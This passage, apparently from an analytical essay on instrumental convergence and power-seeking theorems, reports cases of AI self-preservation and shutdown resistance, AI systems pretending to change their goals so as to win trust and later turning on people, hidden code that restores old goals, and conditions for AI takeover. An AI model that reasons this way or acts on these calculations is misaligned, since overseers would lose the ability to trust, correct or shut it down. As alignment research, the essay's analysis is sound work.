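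The observer may even stop paying *because* the agent can't undo what it did. Suppose Bobble spends $10,000 building a sealed program that can serve only Alice, expecting her to pay $25,000. Once the program is built, Alice can offer $5,000 instead. Bobble has no other use for the program, so accepting is better than refusing, but it still loses $5,000 overall. If Bobble foresees this, it won't build the program unless Alice commits to the price at the same time. A mediator or an enforced contract could make this possible, since neither side would be committed until both were.

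Commitments that expire are safer for the agent, but the other party can often wait for them to end. A robber who knows when a vault's time lock opens each morning can come at that hour, and a house seller who can wait a few months until Schelling's board can meet again has no need to accept $16,000. The commitment has to last longer than the other party is willing to wait, and the agent often has to guess how long that is.

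## Do these cases weaken the claim that open options serve almost any goal?

An AI system takes a risk when it permanently gives up an option. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek resources and open options. It implies that an AI system should seldom want to give up an option permanently.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also gather energy, matter and computing power, because these help with almost any goal.

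Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Newcomb's problem and the night cashier show that the claim fails in some situations where others respond to what the agent would do. The claim still covers the same range of goals, since a predictor that leaves the box empty for flexible agents does so whatever they want the money for.

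### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed

Both writers saw part of the problem. An agent normally has a reason to preserve its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. A robot that wants to win at chess expects to win fewer games if it comes to prefer draughts. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first is a goal that refers to its own stored form, and the second is a goal so long that deleting parts of it saves useful storage. He thought these two were unlikely to matter much. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent could add a taste for revenge to its goals, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and reveal the new goals to deter a potential attacker.

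Bostrom extended this to deals. An agent may miss out on good agreements if its partners can't trust it to do its part. So it may want to make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, and to let others verify that it has this goal.

These changes precommit the agent by altering what it wants. Afterwards it can still skip its revenge or break its promise, but it no longer wants to, so it has turned itself into an abstainer. Parfit's hitchhiker couldn't do this just by deciding to, but an AI system that can edit its own goals perhaps could.

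Bostrom makes a related point about knowledge in a footnote. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the payoff from the best decision made with it, minus the payoff from the best decision made without it. This can't be negative, because an agent can ignore what it learns, just as it can ignore an extra option. Bostrom notes that the proof assumes agents aren't transparent to each other. Alice lost a profitable business because she was able to learn Bob's password, which shows what can happen when that assumption fails.

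He was also cautious about resources. He wrote that if an agent can't rule out the existence of others as powerful as itself, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources, in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

### An AI that others can partly read

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop Omohundro's third exception at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They think an AI would usually want to change its goals only if it expects to do better by its old goals after the change, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

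In their story, an AI that wants only paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier for people to read. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later still, it makes itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

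How much an AI would change its goals depends on how powerful other agents are. If it is by far the most powerful, it needn't care how others treat it and can keep its goals. With a few rivals strong enough to matter, it would probably make some changes. If it has many equal competitors and falling slightly behind means destruction, Miller and colleagues argue that it would give up almost all its original goals in favour of ones that make others treat it well. The survivors might then all want nearly the same things, so agents would converge on final goals as well as the means to them.

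Miller and colleagues present these cases as an objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In their cases, how an AI rewrites its goals depends on how intelligent it is. Häggström (2020) reports that the published version's title refers to the "strong" orthogonality thesis. They accept that one could also read the cases as exceptions to the claim that agents will preserve their goals.

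They don't think a readable AI would always want fewer options. Suppose an AI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if he can't tell which it is. If he knows that the AI can lie, he learns nothing from what it says, so he raids the fields. If he knows that it can't lie, the AI will tell him when the castle is strong, so he will take silence to mean that it is weak.

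Suppose a raid reduces the AI's reward by 10 and losing the castle reduces it by 100. An AI that can lie always loses 10, while one that can't lie loses 50 on average. The AI is therefore better off if it can lie and the attacker knows it can. If a raid reduced its reward by more than 50, the AI would be better off visibly unable to lie.

An AI that rewrites its goals can also end up working against its original ones. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might form an alliance in which each gives half weight to both products. They might then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they would agree. The former paperclip maximiser would then have chosen, in two steps, to work against paperclips. Miller and colleagues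 suggest that it should have ruled out, at the first step, any later change that was worse by its original goals. So even an AI that rewrites its goals has a reason to protect the old ones.

### What the theorems assume

Several researchers have tried to prove the convergence claim mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. Actions in a region may use up or produce resources, and the agent cares only about the final state of the regions. Suppose that taking resources from one region yields at least as much as it uses up, and that those resources make possible a better plan than any the agent could carry out without them. They prove that if the agent doesn't care about that region, every optimal plan takes resources from it.

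In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy, and can spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except one, whose bits don't affect the goal. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

Like the reasoning behind V(S), the argument relies on the premise that resources "are never detrimental", because they can only give the agent more freedom of action. In the model, what happens in a region depends on the region's state and what the agent does there. If Newcomb's boxes stood in one of the regions, the opaque box would start out full or empty regardless of the agent, and the best plan would be to take both boxes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that separating the agent from its environment is unsatisfactory, and that their model handles other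 agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions.

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper proves that when such a process has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

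*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the central result that if the futures an agent can reach from one state include a copy of those it can reach from another, the first state gives it at least as much power for most reward functions. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there if its reward function were random.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has a small example in which the agent can end up staying forever in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. In the long run, only the reward of the state where it stays matters. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in at most about a quarter of the shuffles, so at least three-quarters favour avoiding it. This share grows with the number of states. The same paper suggests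 that only one reward function in a million might make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These models include no one who looks at the agent's policy, so the agent's next state and the reward it gets there don't depend on what it would do in situations that never arise.

To see how much this matters, add an overseer to the example with four states. Before releasing the agent, she simulates it to find out whether it would obey an order to shut down. If it would resist, she never releases it, which amounts to shutdown. If it would obey, she releases it, and there is a 10% chance that she later gives the order. Let *b* be the best reward among the other three states and *s* the reward for shutdown. The two policies are worth:

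would obey: 0.9 × b + 0.1 × s

would resist: s

Obeying is better whenever *b* is greater than *s*, which is true in three-quarters of the shuffles when all four rewards differ. Without the simulation, the agent would be released either way, and resisting would be better in those same three-quarters. The overseer's forecast therefore reverses which choice is better for most of the goals, even though the goals and the four states are the same.

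The theorems still hold in environments that respond only to actions, but they do not show that an agent with a random goal will resist shutdown when others can forecast whether it would. They also don't settle what happens when the shutdown order comes. By then the agent has already been released, and resisting would still get it *b* instead of *s*, so it will obey only if something binds it or if it is an agent that sticks to the better policy.

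The theorems have limits unrelated to forecasts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses "tend to" to mean that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, which is a claim about ideal agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume rewards add up over time and make substantial assumptions about the situations agents face. We also can't infer much about a particular AI system from a count of reward functions unless we can treat its goals as a random draw. *Instrumental Convergence?* grants that assumption for the sake of argument, but developers at least try to influence their systems' goals.

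### Does the million support the rule?

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that Newcomb's problem confirms it. The one-boxer gives up an option worth $1,000 and gets $1,000,000, which lets him do everything he could do with $1,000 and more. The agent that would obey its overseer gets a 90% chance of choosing among three states it otherwise couldn't reach. The cashier gives up a combination but is less likely to be shot, and he needs to be alive for nearly everything else he wants. On this view agents still want options, but they should count the options a policy makes available, not only those they hold at one moment.

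The reply is mostly right, but it needs a definition of an option that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If every gain counts as a gain in options, the rule can never be wrong. Shuffling rewards gives a suitable test. Suppose giving up an option leads to a choice among *n* final states and keeping it leads to a choice among *m* others. If all the rewards differ, the best state is in the first group in *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the shuffles. If *n* is ten and *m* is three, giving up the option is better for ten goals in thirteen.

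If the reward for inflexibility is a single thing that leads to nothing else, such as a statue in the agent's honour that nobody can sell, and the agent could reach three other states instead, only one goal in four favours giving up the option. Likewise, the traveller who can go only to Mount Olympus does better against Death than one who predictably chooses between the two cities, but he has gained no options. The Tempting Button is another such case, because its rewards don't affect which room the agent enters next.

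The reply fails in these cases because an agent that wants the reward has a good reason to lack an option and gains no other options in return. But only agents that want that particular reward have this reason. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to become inflexible only if the reward is useful for almost any goal, as money, safety and freedom from shutdown are.

The revised rule is harder to use for prediction. An AI system that accepts restrictions looks like one that isn't seeking power under the simple version, but under the revised version it may be accepting them because of what it gets in exchange. Some exchanges are also hard to rank. Schelling's voter gives up the power to prove how she voted and becomes safe from threats, and it isn't obvious whether this leaves her with more options or fewer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that agents often face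 options that no relevant notion of power ranks, and that the convergence thesis then doesn't help us predict what they will do.

The revised rule also depends on when the agent counts its options. At his front door, Parfit's hitchhiker has more options if he keeps the money, but if we count from the desert, he has more if he is a person who pays. An agent that considers one act at a time will therefore follow the revised rule only if it gets a chance to bind itself beforehand.

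### Binding oneself or pretending

Parfit's point that a person does best by seeming trustworthy while remaining self-interested applies here too. Miller and colleagues think an AI would do better to convince others falsely that it had changed its goals than to change them. The AI in their story would have preferred to keep its goals, fool people into thinking it was friendly while it grew more intelligent, and then turn on them.

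The sum for the coding assistant that had to pass tests carries over, where *R* is what the agent gains if others trust it and *D* is what it gains further by deviating, both measured by its original goals. But others may also distrust an agent that has really bound itself. If they trust it with probability *a*, and a pretender with probability *f*, pretending is better when

f/a > R/(R + D)

If *D* is a thousandth of *R*, a pretender must win trust 99.9% as often as an agent that is really bound. If *D* equals *R*, half as often is enough, and if *D* is ten times *R*, about 9% is enough. Punishing failed pretenders would raise these figures. Whether an agent does better by pretending or by being bound therefore depends on how hard inflexibility is to fake and how much more the agent could get by deviating. An AI that would turn the whole planet into paperclips has a very large *D*, so the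 agents that worry Omohundro and Bostrom most have the most reason to pretend.

Others can work this out too, and Miller and colleagues expect them to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They predict that many kinds of AI will then want to show convincingly that their goals have changed, and may adopt goals that others can easily verify in their code. A group of AIs might submit their code to a shared program that reveals only their goals. If everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, others will also trust it less if it doesn't. Being believed might therefore become a convergent goal too.

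Even a real change of goals may not last. Before changing, an AI could hide a virus near its code that restores the old goals years later. After the change it would no longer want the old goals back, but it might not remember whether it had planted such a virus, since its earlier self could have falsified its memories. Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for one. Its partners would also worry about a hidden virus and trust it less, so it would gain less from changing its goals.

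### An AI that might lose

An AI can also have a reason to hold back when nobody can read its goals. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict, so it has less motive to start one. Its choice depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating, compared with attacking and winning or attacking and losing.

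If victory is worth 1, defeat 0, and cooperation *c*, the AI does better to fight only if its chance of winning is greater than *c*. If cooperation would give it 95% of what it could get by winning, it needs a chance above 95%. If its wants are so large that cooperation would give it only 1%, a 2% chance is enough. The pretender's choice has the same form, where *R* is the value of cooperation and *R* + *D* the value of victory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which agents trade as long as trade brings them more than taking what they want by force.

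Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, in case developers can't make AI reliably safe. He also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would get from cooperating and what it would get from winning. The second proposal would require people to give up an option, because without the commitment they could offer a generous share while the AI is dangerous and take it back once it isn't.

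The AI has a reason to cooperate only while it doubts it would win, and Goldstein's point that its chances may rise later applies here too. By Miller and colleagues' account, an AI also stops needing other people's trust once it is far stronger than everyone else. The AI in their story eventually becomes that strong, but it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips because it really changed its goals when it was weak. If it had only pretended to change them, it would now have no reason to wait.
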